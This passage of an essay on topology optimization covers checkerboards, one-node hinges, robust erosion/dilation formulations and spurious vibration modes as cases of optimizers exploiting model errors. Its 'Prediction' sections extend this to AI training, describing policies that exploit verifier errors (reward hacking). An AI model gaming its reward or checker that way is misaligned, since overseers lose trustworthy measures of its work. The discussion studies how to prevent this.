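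where $x$ is the density and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two coordinates. Along either axis, density needs a distance of at least $1/G$ to rise from 0 to 1, and as much again to fall back. A bar that reaches full density, measured across its grey edges, must then be at least $2/G$ wide. Petersson and Sigmund proved in 1998 that this problem has an optimum and that finite element designs converge to it. But the method adds up to two constraints per element, or 10,800 for the finer MBB beam, and Sigmund and Petersson consider it too slow for practical use.

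### How the perimeter limit favours some directions

Perimeter control also shows that a remedy can introduce an error of its own. The usual program adds up the edges between elements of different density. On a square mesh, a diagonal edge of length *L* becomes a staircase, with horizontal steps that add up to $L/\sqrt2$ and vertical steps that add up to the same amount. The measured length is

$$\frac{L}{\sqrt2}+\frac{L}{\sqrt2}=\sqrt2\,L\approx 1.41\,L .$$

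Smaller elements produce more and smaller steps with the same total length, so the error stays at 41% however fine the mesh. For an edge at an angle θ to the mesh, the ratio of stepped length to true length is $|\cos\theta|+|\sin\theta|$, which equals 1 only for edges parallel to the elements.

The optimizer can therefore reduce the measured perimeter by aligning edges with the mesh. A round hole of diameter *D* has a true perimeter of 3.14*D*, but the program measures 4*D*, the same as for a square hole that would just enclose it. The square removes 27% more area for the same measured perimeter.

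Petersson proved that designs found in this way converge as the mesh gets finer. However, they converge to the solution of a problem that defines perimeter differently, counting each edge as the sum of its horizontal and vertical extents. Designs can therefore agree across meshes even when the program is not solving the problem the engineer intended.

### The sensitivity filter

The filter in Sigmund's program limits detail without adding any constraints. It is the fixed-radius extension of his eight-neighbour filter, and it replaces the sensitivity of each element *k* with

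$$\widehat{\frac{\partial c}{\partial x_k}}=\frac{\sum_i H_i\,x_i\,\dfrac{\partial c}{\partial x_i}}{x_k\sum_i H_i},\qquad H_i=\max\bigl(0,\;r_{\min}-\text{dist}(k,i)\bigr).$$

The weight $H_i$ is largest for the element itself and falls steadily to zero at a distance of $r_{\min}$.

Take a row of elements that lie side by side and stretch equally, as parallel bars under a stiff plate would. All have a density of 0.5 except for a slightly denser bar at 0.6. With *p* = 3 and one unit of strain energy per solid element, the size of each sensitivity is $3x^2$, or 1.08 in the bar and 0.75 elsewhere. If the radius is two element widths, an element has a weight of 2 and its two neighbours have a weight of 1 each. For a bar one element wide, the filtered value in the bar is

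$$\frac{2(0.6)(1.08)+2(0.5)(0.75)}{4(0.6)}=0.853 .$$

| Size of the sensitivity | In the bar | Next to the bar | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.08 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Filter, bar one element wide | 0.853 | 0.887 | 0.75 |
| Filter, bar two elements wide | 0.966 | 0.887 | 0.75 |

Without the filter, the optimizer moves material into the bar, however thin it is. With the filter, the elements beside a one-element bar have a higher value than the bar itself, so the optimizer moves material outwards and the bar widens. A two-element bar still has a higher value than the elements beside it, so it continues to grow.

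If the elements are half the size but the physical radius stays the same, the radius is four element widths and the thin bar is two elements wide. The bar's filtered value is 0.824, against 0.921 next to it, so the bar still spreads. The filter suppresses the same physical detail on both meshes.

A sensitivity filter keeps the design from changing with the mesh only if the filter's radius stays the same in physical units. *Sliced Tensor Operators for Large-Scale Topology Optimization* (2026) uses a version of this filter on a three-dimensional beam with up to 128 million elements. It sets the radius to √3 element widths on every mesh, so the radius shrinks from 1.8% of the beam's length on the coarsest mesh to 0.2% on the finest. This can suppress single-element detail on each mesh, but it also lets the optimizer use finer detail each time the mesh is refined.

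Sigmund and Petersson found that a fixed filter radius produced mesh-independent designs in practice, similar to those from slope constraints, with little extra computation. But like the eight-neighbour version, the filter was heuristic, and nobody had proved that an optimum existed.

### Existence and convergence proofs

In 2001, Bourdin gave a proof for a different kind of filter, which averages the densities instead of the sensitivities and computes the stiffness of each point from the averaged density. This filter changes the problem itself, and differentiating the changed problem gives the sensitivities.

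With the filter, splitting a bar stops being worthwhile below a certain size. If solid and void stripes are much narrower than the filter radius, the averaged density is about 0.5 everywhere, and with *p* = 3 the computed stiffness is one eighth that of solid material. Stripes much wider than the radius keep most of their stiffness.

The existence proof uses the same effect. In a sequence of designs whose compliance approaches the lowest possible value, the densities may alternate more and more finely without converging. Their averages over a fixed radius do converge, however, at least for a subsequence. The stiffness depends only on these averages, so it converges too, and the limit is a permitted design that attains the lowest compliance. Bourdin also proved that finite element solutions approach such an optimum as the mesh gets finer, as long as the filter stays fixed.

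His experiments on a beam used two filter radii:

| Mesh | Compliance, radius 0.015 | Compliance, radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 × 20 | 223.42 | 309.10 |
| 90 × 30 | 232.32 | 283.52 |
| 150 × 50 | 232.52 | 281.65 |
| 195 × 65 | 224.49 | not reported |

On the coarsest mesh, the smaller filter covers only one element and has no effect. The design contains checkerboards, and Bourdin rejects its low compliance as artificial. From 90 × 30 elements upwards, the checkerboards disappear and the layout stays the same. The compliance is less steady. It drops by 3.5% on the finest mesh, perhaps because the optimizer converges so slowly, taking 9,937 iterations on that run. The larger filter radius makes the design less stiff, raising the compliance on the 150 × 50 mesh by 21%.

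It is less clear whether the proof also justifies Sigmund's filter. Bourdin says on a later web page, *Filters*, that his sensitivities are "exactly" those of the original filter, but his 2001 paper mentions only "some similarities". The row of elements supports the paper's weaker claim. With a bar one element wide, Bourdin's method gives a sensitivity of 0.867 in the bar and 0.828 next to it, whereas Sigmund's filter gives the higher value next to the bar. With Bourdin's method, the bar keeps gaining density, and the averaging spreads its stiffness instead.

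Earlier proofs for filtered densities showed that finite element designs approach some local optimum, but not which one, so the best design might not be among those approached. They also showed only that the densities before filtering converge on average. A pattern of ever finer solid and void stripes converges on average to grey, although every point in it remains either solid or void. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* proves that finite element designs approach every isolated optimum, and that the densities themselves converge.

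An optimum is isolated if no other optimum lies arbitrarily close to it. It is an open question whether the optima of SIMP with a filter are isolated, though they appear to be in many practical cases. The proof does not cover sensitivity filtering.

Density filters also have a practical drawback. Talischi and Paulino point out that density can't change quickly across a smooth filter, so stronger control of detail produces wider grey edges. Later methods push the filtered densities back towards solid or void, a step called projection. Talischi and Paulino instead added a penalty for steep changes to the objective:

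$$\tilde J(x)=J(x)+\frac{\beta}{2}\int|\nabla x|^2 ,$$

where *J* combines compliance with the cost of material. The penalty grows as a design gains detail, which guarantees an optimum. Their optimizer takes an ordinary step to reduce *J*, smooths the result and then returns any density outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit. The smoothing resembles a filter, but it follows from the stated objective, and the final designs were almost entirely solid or void.

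Even a better optimizer needs such a limit. *Analysis of the SiMPL method for density-based topology optimization* (2024) studies a recent optimizer and relies on a filter to guarantee that a solution exists.

### Re-analysing the finished design

A filter doesn't remove the solver's errors, but an engineer can check the final design for them by keeping it fixed and recomputing its compliance with a finer mesh or better elements. Optimizing again on the finer mesh is a different test, because it changes the design as well as the solver.

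For compliance, the error of a standard solver has a known direction. The true compliance of a design can be written as

$$c=\max_v\,\bigl[\,2F(v)-a(v,v)\,\bigr],$$

where *v* is any deformation the supports allow, *F(v)* is the work of the loads and *a(v,v)* is twice the stored energy. A solver considers only the deformations that its elements can represent, so the maximum it finds can't be higher than the true one. As long as the elements fit together exactly and the program evaluates the energy exactly, the computed compliance is never too high. All of the solver's errors therefore make designs look stiffer than they are.

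Refining a mesh by dividing each element into smaller ones raises the computed compliance of a fixed design or leaves it unchanged. Optimizing again on the finer mesh tends to lower the compliance, because finer designs become possible. These effects can partly cancel, so an engineer who compares only the final scores from two meshes may see a small difference even when both effects are large.

The same bias affects comparisons between elements. In *Assessing Finite Element Choice in Structural Topology Optimization*, Nayak, Shafeequdheen and Rowthu (2026) optimized several structures with simple triangles, more flexible triangles and four-node squares. Simple triangles gave the lowest compliance in most cases, which they interpret as a sign of stiffer designs. But simple triangles can represent fewer deformations than the more flexible ones, so on the same mesh they would give a lower compliance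 even for an identical design. Nayak and colleagues also estimated the solver's errors and found them smaller for both kinds of triangle than for the squares. Comparing the designs directly would require recomputing the compliance of every design with one finer model.

*Implicit-adjoint finite-volume topology optimization of two-dimensional conjugate heat transfer* (2026) evaluates one fixed heat-conducting layout on meshes of 16 by 16, 24 by 24 and 32 by 32 cells, to separate solver error from the optimizer's behaviour. Changing only the mesh moved the score from −0.0347 to −0.0412, a change of 19%.

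Re-analysis often includes thresholding, which turns every grey element into solid or void before the solver recomputes the compliance. In *Neural topology optimization*, Manoj Sanu, Aragón and Bessa (2024) thresholded designs when they compared a standard optimizer with methods in which a neural network generates the densities. In *Meta-neural Topology Optimization* (2025), thresholding improved the compliance of standard designs by about 6% on average, but that of a neural method's designs by only about 2%, because the neural designs contained less grey to begin with. Much of the neural method's apparent lead came from the way SIMP scores grey elements. The averages leave out designs that thresholding made more than 50% worse, which an engineer would most need to know about.

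Checking a design in a second program can only expose errors that the two programs don't share. Pedrini, Andrade and Ferro (2026), in *An open source Python code for three-dimensional topology optimization in single precision*, recomputed their designs in the commercial program Ansys with the same type of element, and the results agreed to within a few parts in ten billion. That is strong evidence that their code solves its equations correctly, but both programs would make the same error if the element itself were too stiff.

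Pedrini and colleagues also found an error that grows with refinement. When they stored the element's stiffness matrix with fewer digits, rounding gave a small false energy to elements that moved without deforming. On a uniform design, the error in compliance rose from 0.02% to 0.05% between two coarse meshes, and with millions of elements it reached 5.4%. Computing the forces from differences between the movements of neighbouring nodes reduced the error to about 0.001%.

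The conference abstract *Mesh-independent topology optimization in FEniCSx* notes that researchers rarely test whether their designs stay the same when the mesh gets finer.

### Prediction 2: a more accurate score does not repair the wrong problem

The thin columns in the example really are stiffer, so re-analysis with even a perfect solver would have confirmed their score and not exposed the fault. In the notation of the first section, a better solver reduces $S-T$, the difference between the computed and the true score, but does not change $T-W$, the difference between the true score and what the engineer wanted. Engineers solved the problem by changing what they asked for, either accepting composites or limiting detail.

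The same should hold for other optimizers. If an unwanted output still scores highly under a more accurate checker, training against that checker should not remove the behaviour. The trainers would have to change the reward or restrict the permitted outputs. The fault may even become more visible as the optimizer improves, because a more capable policy, like a finer mesh, makes new outputs possible. The prediction is wrong if checking the same requirement more accurately regularly eliminates behaviour that already met it.

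## Hinges that exist only at a single node

Engineers also use topology optimization to design compliant mechanisms, which transmit motion by bending instead of through pins and joints. Each is a single piece of material that needs no assembly, which suits microscopic devices etched from thin layers. In *On the Design of Compliant Mechanisms Using Topology Optimization*, Sigmund (1997) set out a method in which the engineer fixes the positions and directions of the input and output forces and the program finds the layout between them. A standard test problem is the force inverter, in which an actuator pushes one side of the design region to the right and a point on the opposite side should move as far as possible to the left.

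The program often returns stiff bars that touch only at single corners. At such a one-node hinge, two solid elements meet diagonally at a node and the other two elements around it are void, as in a checkerboard. The bars hardly bend, and nearly all the motion comes from rotation at the corners. A part built exactly to this design would fall apart, since no material connects the bars. Both the objective and the solver contribute to the problem.

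### Why the objective favours hinges

A mechanism has to be flexible enough to move and stiff enough to carry its loads. Yin and Ananthasuresh explain in *Design of Distributed Compliant Mechanisms* (2003) that the usual objectives reward both at once, for example by dividing the output's movement by the energy stored in the deformed material. A linkage of rigid bars with free joints moves a long way and stores no energy, so it is the true optimum of the problem as stated. An optimizer limited to elastic material comes as close to that linkage as it can. This is a specification error, because the engineer wanted bending spread throughout the part and the objective doesn't reward that.

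The trouble with concentrated bending is easiest to see in a real neck of material. Suppose that two rigid bars meet at a neck of thickness *t*, equal length *t* and depth *b*, made of a material with stiffness *E*. Simple beam theory, which is only approximate for so short a neck, gives its resistance to turning by an angle φ and the largest strain in it:

$$k=\frac{E\,b\,t^2}{12},\qquad \text{strain}=\frac{\varphi}{2}.$$

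Halving the thickness cuts the resistance to a quarter, so an optimizer keeps shrinking the neck if its objective rewards easy motion. But the strain from turning doesn't fall. A turn of 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, produces a strain of 5%, and most metals deform permanently well below 1%. The neck also carries the force between the bars, and the stress from that force is proportional to 1/*t*, so it grows without limit as the neck shrinks.

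### What the solver computes at a corner

In the finite element model, a hinge can have the free rotation without the stress. A node in a four-node element can move in two directions but has no rotation of its own. The solver keeps two solid elements joined at a shared corner, so the corner transmits forces, but only the very soft void elements resist a change in the angle between them. An element that rotates rigidly around the corner doesn't deform, so the solver computes no stress from the rotation. The model spreads the force passing through the corner over a whole element, which keeps the stress from that force finite.

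In the model, the contact is therefore roughly as strong as a bar one element wide, but almost as free to turn as a pin. No real joint made of elastic material has both properties. This may explain why researchers describe the same error in opposite ways. Sigmund, in *Manufacturing tolerant topology optimization* (2009), calls the hinges "artificially stiff", and they do resist being pulled apart, whereas Yin and Ananthasuresh emphasize how little they resist turning.

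Yin and Ananthasuresh tested the single-node contact on its own. They divided a square into four smaller squares, gave the top-left and bottom-right squares the full stiffness of the material, and gave the other two a much lower stiffness, which they varied. They held the right edge of the bottom-right square, applied a force at the top-left corner and computed the movement with the commercial program Abaqus.

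The structure quickly became more flexible as the two soft squares became softer. Void elements usually have about a hundred-thousandth or a millionth of the stiffness of solid ones, and even this gave the contact some resistance, so it was not a perfect pin. More importantly for design, the stress at the contact was not necessarily large. Yin and Ananthasuresh concluded that optimizers were "exploiting a loophole in the finite element model" and in the way the program describes designs.

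### A stress limit that misses the hinge

Real hinges fail from high local stress, but a stress limit can't exclude one-node hinges without also excluding sound designs. The program has to compute the stress with the same finite element model, and Yin and Ananthasuresh point out that the computed stress at a one-node hinge is usually no larger than at harmless places, such as where the mechanism is anchored.

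To make the limit more selective, they replaced stress with distortion energy, the part of the stored energy that comes from a change of shape, which engineers commonly use to predict when a metal will yield. They multiplied it by a very large factor in any element that was part of a corner contact. On a mesh of 60 by 60 elements, the optimizer then added a single element beside each contact. The bars no longer met at a point, but the motion still came from a few tiny necks.

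Yin and Ananthasuresh explain the failure by the fact that nearly all the stored energy in these mechanisms is distortion energy. Limiting that energy therefore requires more stiffness, and requiring both stiffness and motion had favoured hinges in the first place. The experiment also separates the effect of solver error from that of the objective. Penalizing the corner contacts removed the places where the solver was most wrong, but the objective still favoured concentrated bending.

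In their second attempt, they measured rotation. At each node, the program computes 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle by which the element edges on either side have turned relative to each other. The new objective divides the output movement by the square root of the sum of these values, so a few large rotations lower the score. In a hinged design, a few nodes had large values and the rest were below 0.0025, which corresponds to an angle of about 4 degrees. In the design from the new objective, every node was below 0.0025. The same solver computed both stress and rotation, but only its stress values were wrong. The corner contacts disappeared in all three examples, though in one the bending remained partly concentrated.

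The original score wrongly ranked the hinged designs above the new ones, because the hinged ones seemed to move further in the optimizer's model. Yin and Ananthasuresh then drew both kinds as solid parts, replacing each corner contact with a short, narrow beam, and analysed them again. The new designs were now generally more flexible, and in one pair the new design moved about ten times as far under the same force. They milled that pair from polypropylene sheet and confirmed the difference by moving the parts by hand.

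De Leon, Alexandersen and colleagues (2015) found that a stress constraint did reduce hinges when they used a different approximation of the maximum stress and a projection method of the kind described below, though the design still changed with the mesh. Assis da Silva, Teófilo Beck and Sigmund (2019) describe in *Topology optimization of compliant mechanisms with stress constraints and manufacturing error robustness* how they produced a stress-limited inverter and gripper that performed well as drawn but broke apart when slightly thinned.

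### Rules, filters and projections

Another approach, from Poulsen's *A simple scheme to prevent checkerboard patterns and one-node connected hinges* (2002), is to forbid the pattern directly with a single constraint that takes little computation and whose value should ideally be zero. Such a constraint can remove corner contacts without removing the incentive to concentrate the bending. An optimizer may replace a contact with a neck one element wide, as the extra elements in Yin and Ananthasuresh's first attempt show, and that neck gets thinner whenever the mesh is refined. Sigmund wrote in 2009 that, despite many attempts, nobody had eliminated the hinges in a way that was systematic, efficient and independent of the mesh.

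A density filter turns a corner contact into a small grey region, which is so soft under SIMP that it still works as a hinge. Sigmund compared three filters on an inverter of 100 by 50 elements, with a weak output spring chosen to bring out the problem. The sensitivity filter gave somewhat blurred one-node hinges and an output movement of 2.25. The density filter gave thin grey hinges and a movement of 2.13. A "close" filter, which fills small holes by thickening the design and then thinning it again, gave crisp one-node hinges and the best score, a movement of 2.55.

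Projection removes the grey by pushing filtered densities towards 0 or 1. If $\tilde x$ is the filtered density of an element, a common formula for its projected density is

$$\hat x=\frac{\tanh(\beta\eta)+\tanh\bigl(\beta(\tilde x-\eta)\bigr)}{\tanh(\beta\eta)+\tanh\bigl(\beta(1-\eta)\bigr)} .$$

Densities above the threshold *η* go up and those below it go down, more sharply as *β* increases. At *η* = 0.5 and *β* = 1, a density of 0.55 stays at about 0.55. At *β* = 32 it becomes 0.96, while 0.45 becomes 0.04. Programs raise *β* gradually, because a sharp step gives the optimizer hardly any useful sensitivities.

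The resulting designs are crisp but can again contain details much smaller than the filter radius. Take a straight solid bar of width *w* in the unfiltered design, with nothing else nearby and *w* no larger than the filter radius *R*. With the usual cone-shaped weights, applied here across the bar only, the filtered density at a distance *d* from the centre line is

$$\tilde x(d)=\frac{w}{R}-\frac{w^2}{4R^2}-\frac{d^2}{R^2},\qquad |d|\le \frac w2 .$$

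For *w* = 0.6*R*, the density peaks at 0.51. Projection at a threshold of 0.5 keeps only the strip above that density, which is 0.2*R* wide. A slightly narrower bar leaves a thinner strip, and the strip's width can shrink to zero. The filter limits how fast the density changes, but the optimizer can still make the projection cut the peak arbitrarily close to its top.

A threshold of 0 avoids this for solid material, because every element within reach of any material becomes solid. The design then consists of overlapping discs with the radius of the filter, but two discs can still touch at only one point and form a hinge. *Minimum length scale in topology optimization by geometric constraints* attributes the remaining hinges to setting a minimum size for the solid parts but not for the gaps between them. Chaining several thickening and thinning steps doesn't help either. Schevenels and Sigmund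 found that each step ruins the effect of the previous one, so the design has a minimum size for solid or for void but not for both.

### Scoring eroded and dilated versions

The method that worked came from a manufacturing problem. Etching can remove too much material or too little, which makes every part of a device thinner or thicker than drawn. Sigmund modelled these errors with two image-processing operations, erosion, which strips a layer from the solid parts, and dilation, which adds one. In this method, called the robust formulation, the program scores the eroded and dilated versions along with the original at every step, and the optimizer improves whichever performs worst. Erosion disconnects a one-node hinge, so the worst version of a hinged design scores very badly.

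Sigmund's first attempt with all three versions went wrong because the optimizer had, in his words, "taken advantage of a flaw in the problem formulation". The eroded and dilated inverters both moved 2.00 and the original moved 2.19. Only the worst score counted, so the optimizer could make the original somewhat worse without lowering the overall score. It filled parts of the original with a grey, checkerboard-like pattern. Dilation turned this pattern into extra solid material, which improved the dilated version, and the pattern didn't disturb the eroded one. The dilated version filled 52% of the region, although the original was limited to 30%.

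He then dropped the dilated version and scored only the other two. With the filter radius from the comparison of filters, the hinges disappeared, and both versions moved 1.69. That is 25% less than the hinged design from the sensitivity filter moved, although the hinged design's figure relied on the solver's error. The layout was the same on meshes half and twice as fine, with movements of 1.68 and 1.67.

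A revised version from 2011 brought back all three designs. It computes them from the same filtered densities, using a high threshold for the eroded design, a middle one for the intermediate design and a low one for the dilated design. In the notation of Assis da Silva and colleagues, slightly simplified, the problem is

$$\min_x\;\max\bigl(u(\hat x_{\text{ero}}),\,u(\hat x_{\text{int}}),\,u(\hat x_{\text{dil}})\bigr)$$

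$$\text{subject to}\quad V(\hat x_{\text{dil}})\le V_{\text{dil}}^{*},\qquad K(\hat x_j)\,U_j=F\ \text{ for each version } j,\qquad 0\le x\le 1 .$$

Here *u* is the output displacement, which is negative in the desired direction. The volume limit now applies to the dilated design, so the optimizer can no longer use material that the limit doesn't count, as it did before. The program adjusts this limit every few steps so that the intermediate design, which goes to the manufacturer, ends up with the intended volume.

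The flaw can return if the volume limit no longer constrains the design. When Assis da Silva and colleagues added strict stress limits, the best mechanisms were so slender that they didn't use all the permitted material, and the optimizer again put useless material into the dilated design. The researchers had to add a penalty on the dilated design's volume to the objective.

The straight bar from the projection example shows how the extra versions restore a minimum size. Suppose the thresholds are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, as in the inverter of Assis da Silva and colleagues. A bar that the mechanism needs must survive in the eroded version, so its filtered density has to reach 0.75 somewhere. By the formula, this requires *w* = *R*, and the intermediate version of that bar is also *R* wide. The strip of 0.2*R* is impossible because its filtered density peaks at 0.51, so it would vanish in the eroded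 version. The argument fails for bars that the eroded version can work without. As *Minimum length scale in topology optimization by geometric constraints* notes, the method therefore guarantees a minimum size only if all the versions have the same topology (the same connections and holes).

### How much robustness costs

Lazarov, Schevenels and Sigmund (2011), in *Robust design of large-displacement compliant mechanisms*, compared two designs for an inverter 300 micrometres long. They optimized the first at a single threshold of 0.5, which produced one-node hinges and a computed movement of 29.12 micrometres. At a threshold of 0.6 this design broke into separate pieces, and at 0.4 its hinges filled with material and it became very stiff. They optimized the second design for its average movement and its spread over thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7.

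| Range of thresholds | Hinged design: average movement (standard deviation) | Robust design: average movement (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 11.05 µm (10.57) | 9.58 µm (3.46) |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 6.23 µm (8.84) | 8.96 µm (5.80) |

The robust design moved further on average and varied less over the wider range of perturbations. Over the narrower range, the hinged design had the higher average, even though some versions of it were useless. An optimizer that maximized only the average over small perturbations could therefore keep the hinges. Using larger perturbations, penalizing the spread or optimizing for the worst case would each discourage them.

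The number of versions matters too. Lazarov and colleagues ran most of their optimization with only two thresholds and computed a standard deviation of 1.0 for the resulting design. When they recomputed it with 31 thresholds, it was 5.83. Two points give a poor estimate of spread for any design, and rewarding a small spread favors designs whose movement agrees at exactly those two points. Lazarov and colleagues warn in their 2016 review that optimizers often tune designs to the sampled versions in this way, leaving the versions in between unreliable.

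Each version requires its own solution of the finite element equations at every step, so three versions roughly triple the work, although the solutions are independent and can run in parallel. For mechanisms, according to the review, the worst version has always been the eroded or the dilated one, so skipping the intermediate solution saves about a third of the work. For compliance, the eroded version is always the worst because it has the least material, so one solution is enough. Even so, according to the review, the extra computation, including the many steps needed to raise *β* slowly, was the main reason industry had not adopted the method.

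*Minimum length scale in topology optimization by geometric constraints* instead imposes a minimum size directly, which takes less computation because it doesn't require solving for extra versions of the design. According to the review, mechanisms designed this way performed slightly better as drawn, but their performance varied much more when the thickness changed.

### Errors that the perturbations don't cover

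The robust formulation protects a design only against the changes included in the optimization. Sigmund optimized his inverter for the original and eroded versions but left out the dilated one, so it moved 1.69 in the first two and only 0.73 when dilated. To allow for errors in both directions, he proposed sending the manufacturer a design halfway between the original and the eroded version.

Erosion and dilation also change the thickness by the same amount everywhere. *Robust topology optimization accounting for spatially varying manufacturing errors* (Schevenels, Lazarov and Sigmund, 2011) extended the method to errors that differ from place to place. The 2016 review reports that accounting for such errors made little difference to the layout of mechanisms and stiff structures, but could greatly change devices that guide waves. Other errors, such as a load from an unexpected direction,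 need separate perturbations.

A perturbation also has to affect the flaw. The review describes a gripper that still had hinges after it was optimized over eroded and dilated versions. Those versions were made with a pair of operations that approximately replace each density with the lowest or highest value nearby. In an area of uniform grey, these values are the same, so the eroded and dilated versions can be identical there. When the tanh formula was used instead, the hinges disappeared, because different thresholds always give different densities.

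Good movement in every version doesn't guarantee low stress. Assis da Silva and colleagues took robust mechanisms designed without a stress limit and varied their thickness in small steps. The movement stayed steady, but the highest stress jumped unpredictably. When they applied a stress limit to all three versions, the highest stress stayed nearly constant, but the mechanisms moved less. They checked these results with separate meshes that followed the smooth outline of each part. On those meshes, stress exceeded the limit by up to 14%, compared with less than 4% on the optimizer's own mesh.

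Finally, comparing thick and thin versions of a mechanism doesn't reveal errors they share, such as a solver's assumption that movements are small. In the examples of Lazarov, Schevenels and Sigmund, switching from small-movement to large-movement theory changed the performance by 15 to 20%. The preference for concentrated bending can also remain. Sigmund found that his robust designs bent along their whole length only if the filter was about as wide as the bars. With a smaller filter, they again bent in only a few places, though these were now solid necks that could survive erosion.

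### Prediction 3: perturb the output instead of asking the same model again

The stress limit failed because the model computed stress wrongly at the hinge. The rotation measure came from the same model but worked because the model computed rotation correctly. A second check can therefore use the same program as the first, as long as the error that makes the exploit possible doesn't affect it.

For other optimizers, this suggests that a second score based on the same mistaken judgement as the first should also miss the exploit. Scoring several altered versions of each output should work better when the exploit depends on a detail that the alterations destroy and good outputs can do without. For example, if a particular phrase triggers the verifier's error, rewording answers before scoring should remove the advantage. Trainers of simulated robots do something similar when they vary the simulator's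 physics. Neither method should help against an error that all the versions share, and an optimizer may learn to score well under a small, fixed set of alterations.

The prediction would lose support if repeating the same flawed judgement stopped exploits as well as an independent check does, or if policies trained on altered versions kept using fragile exploits as often as policies trained on single outputs.

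## Solver errors that make good designs look bad

Optimizers produce checkerboards and one-node hinges because the solver overestimates how well they perform. A solver can also underestimate a good design, which drives the optimizer away from it. Engineers ran into this problem when they optimized structures for vibration and buckling, and when they limited the stress in trusses (frames of straight bars).

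### Vibrations in empty space

A structure vibrates freely in certain patterns, called modes, each with its own frequency. Engineers often want the lowest frequency to be as high as possible, so that an engine or the wind can't make the structure resonate. The solver finds the modes from

$$(K-\omega^2M)\,\varphi=0,\qquad \omega^2=\frac{\varphi^TK\varphi}{\varphi^TM\varphi},$$

where *K* holds the stiffness of the structure, *M* its mass, *φ* the shape of the mode and *ω* its frequency (times 2π). Stiffness raises the frequency and mass lowers it.

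A void element in the model still has a small density *x*. Under SIMP with *p* = 3, its stiffness is $x^3$ but its mass is *x*, so the ratio of stiffness to mass is $x^2$. The leftover material hardly affects compliance because it carries almost no load. In a vibration problem, however, it is very heavy for its stiffness, so it adds slow vibration modes that real empty space, which has no mass, does not have.

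Suppose the lowest true frequency of a structure is 100 Hz, and an empty region next to it would vibrate at 2,000 Hz if it were solid. Frequency is proportional to the square root of the stiffness-to-mass ratio, so at density *x* the region's computed frequency is 2,000*x* Hz. At a density of 0.01, this is 20 Hz, and the solver returns this spurious mode as the structure's lowest. *Investigation of localized modes in topology optimization of dynamic structures* traces such modes to SIMP's penalty. Without the penalty, at *p* = 1, the stiffness-to-mass ratio would be the same at every density.

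The score is the lowest frequency, so a single false mode determines it. The region's frequency rises with its density, so the sensitivities lead the optimizer to put material back where there should be none. Once the region's frequency passes 100 Hz, the real mode is the lowest again and the optimizer removes the material. The search can keep alternating like this, or stop with grey material in the void.

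*Dissipation Dilution-Driven Topology Optimization for Maximizing the Q Factor of Nanomechanical Resonators* (2024) describes early runs in which spurious modes caused sharp drops in the score, more often when the program abruptly increased the sharpness of the projection. These runs used the robust formulation, which scores a design by its worst version. A version with a spurious mode counted as the worst, so the optimizer worked on a fault that the real device didn't have. The runs still converged, but such steps can lead to a poor local optimum. Worst-case scoring therefore makes this kind of error more harmful, even though it removed hinges.

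### New rules for sparse elements

Pedersen (2000), in *Maximization of eigenvalues using topology optimization*, developed a method for removing these modes and applied it to the probe of an atomic force microscope. The remedies change how stiffness or mass depends on density in sparse elements. One option is to make stiffness proportional to density below 0.1, as *x*/100, which joins the SIMP curve at 0.1. Another is to make the mass fall faster than the stiffness, for example as $10^5x^6$. For the region in the example, the computed frequencies are:

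| Density | SIMP | Proportional stiffness below 0.1 | Reduced mass below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 Hz | 2,000 Hz | 2,000 Hz |
| 0.1 | 200 Hz | 200 Hz | 200 Hz |
| 0.05 | 100 Hz | 200 Hz | 566 Hz |
| 0.01 | 20 Hz | 200 Hz | 6,325 Hz |
| 0.001 | 2 Hz | 200 Hz | 200,000 Hz |

Both rules keep the region's computed frequency above the structure's true 100 Hz. *A cluster mean approach for topology optimization of natural frequencies and bandgaps* (2025) uses the second kind of rule to push the false modes to frequencies that the optimizer doesn't consider. Neither rule is certain to work, because a larger region that would vibrate at 500 Hz when solid still has a computed frequency of 50 Hz at a density of 0.1.

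Buckling analysis has a similar problem. The solver looks for the load at which compressive stress overcomes the structure's stiffness, but sparse elements can have too much stress for their stiffness, which produces false buckling modes. Neves and colleagues reported these modes in 1995. One early remedy, according to *Topology optimization under thermo-elastic buckling* (2022), was to ignore the effect of stress in elements whose density and stress were both below set values.

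Such a rule can create the opposite error, making bad designs look good. If a program ignores stress wherever the density is below 0.1, a design with a density of 0.09 everywhere can't buckle in the model, so its computed strength is infinite. The reduced-mass rule has the same weakness, since it gives material of density 0.01 three times the frequency of solid material. An optimizer could exploit either rule unless another requirement, such as a minimum stiffness, excluded these designs.

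Later methods use separate interpolation rules for stiffness and stress. *Towards solving large scale topology optimization problems with buckling constraints* (2019) gives the condition that the ratio between the two must stay bounded as density approaches zero. One way to meet this condition is to give every element a small minimum stiffness that doesn't contribute to its stress. If the minimum is a millionth of the solid value, an element with a density of 0.01 has a stiffness of two millionths and a stress factor of one millionth. At a density of 0.001, the stress factor is a thousandth of the stiffness. *Revisiting topology optimization with buckling constraints* (2018) reports that its interpolation works well when solid material is a million times as stiff as void. *Lattice structure design optimization under localized linear buckling constraints* (2021) points out that the minimum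 has to be large enough to stabilize the void but too small to affect the real buckling loads.

Engineers can test a repair on a structure whose modes they already know. *Finite Strain Topology Optimization with Nonlinear Stability Constraints* (2023) first analysed a compressed column on a mesh that covered only the column, then surrounded it with void elements, and spurious modes appeared. An artificial mass matrix designed to suppress them removed these modes, and the results almost matched those for the column alone.

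Discarding every mode confined to a small area would be risky, because a thin solid bar can really buckle on its own. *Towards solving large scale topology optimization problems with buckling constraints* ignores such real local modes during the search for an overall layout, then deals with them by thickening the material locally.

### The three-bar truss

Stress limits can block the search even when the solver computes every stress correctly. The standard example is a truss of three bars that hang from a ceiling and meet at one joint. Bar 2 is vertical, with length 1. Bars 1 and 3 slope away from it at 45 degrees on either side, each with length √2. Three loads pull on the joint, one at a time: 40 in line with bar 1, 30 straight down, and 20 in line with bar 3. The stress may not exceed 5 in the sloping bars or 20 in the vertical one. The goal is to minimize the weight, which is the sum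 of each bar's length times its cross-sectional area.

Rozvany (2001) recounts in *On design-dependent constraints and singular topologies* that Schmit used mathematical programming in 1960 to find a design with a weight of 15.985. In 1968, Sved and Ginos removed bar 3 and reached a weight of 12.814, so Schmit's design was 24.7% heavier than theirs.

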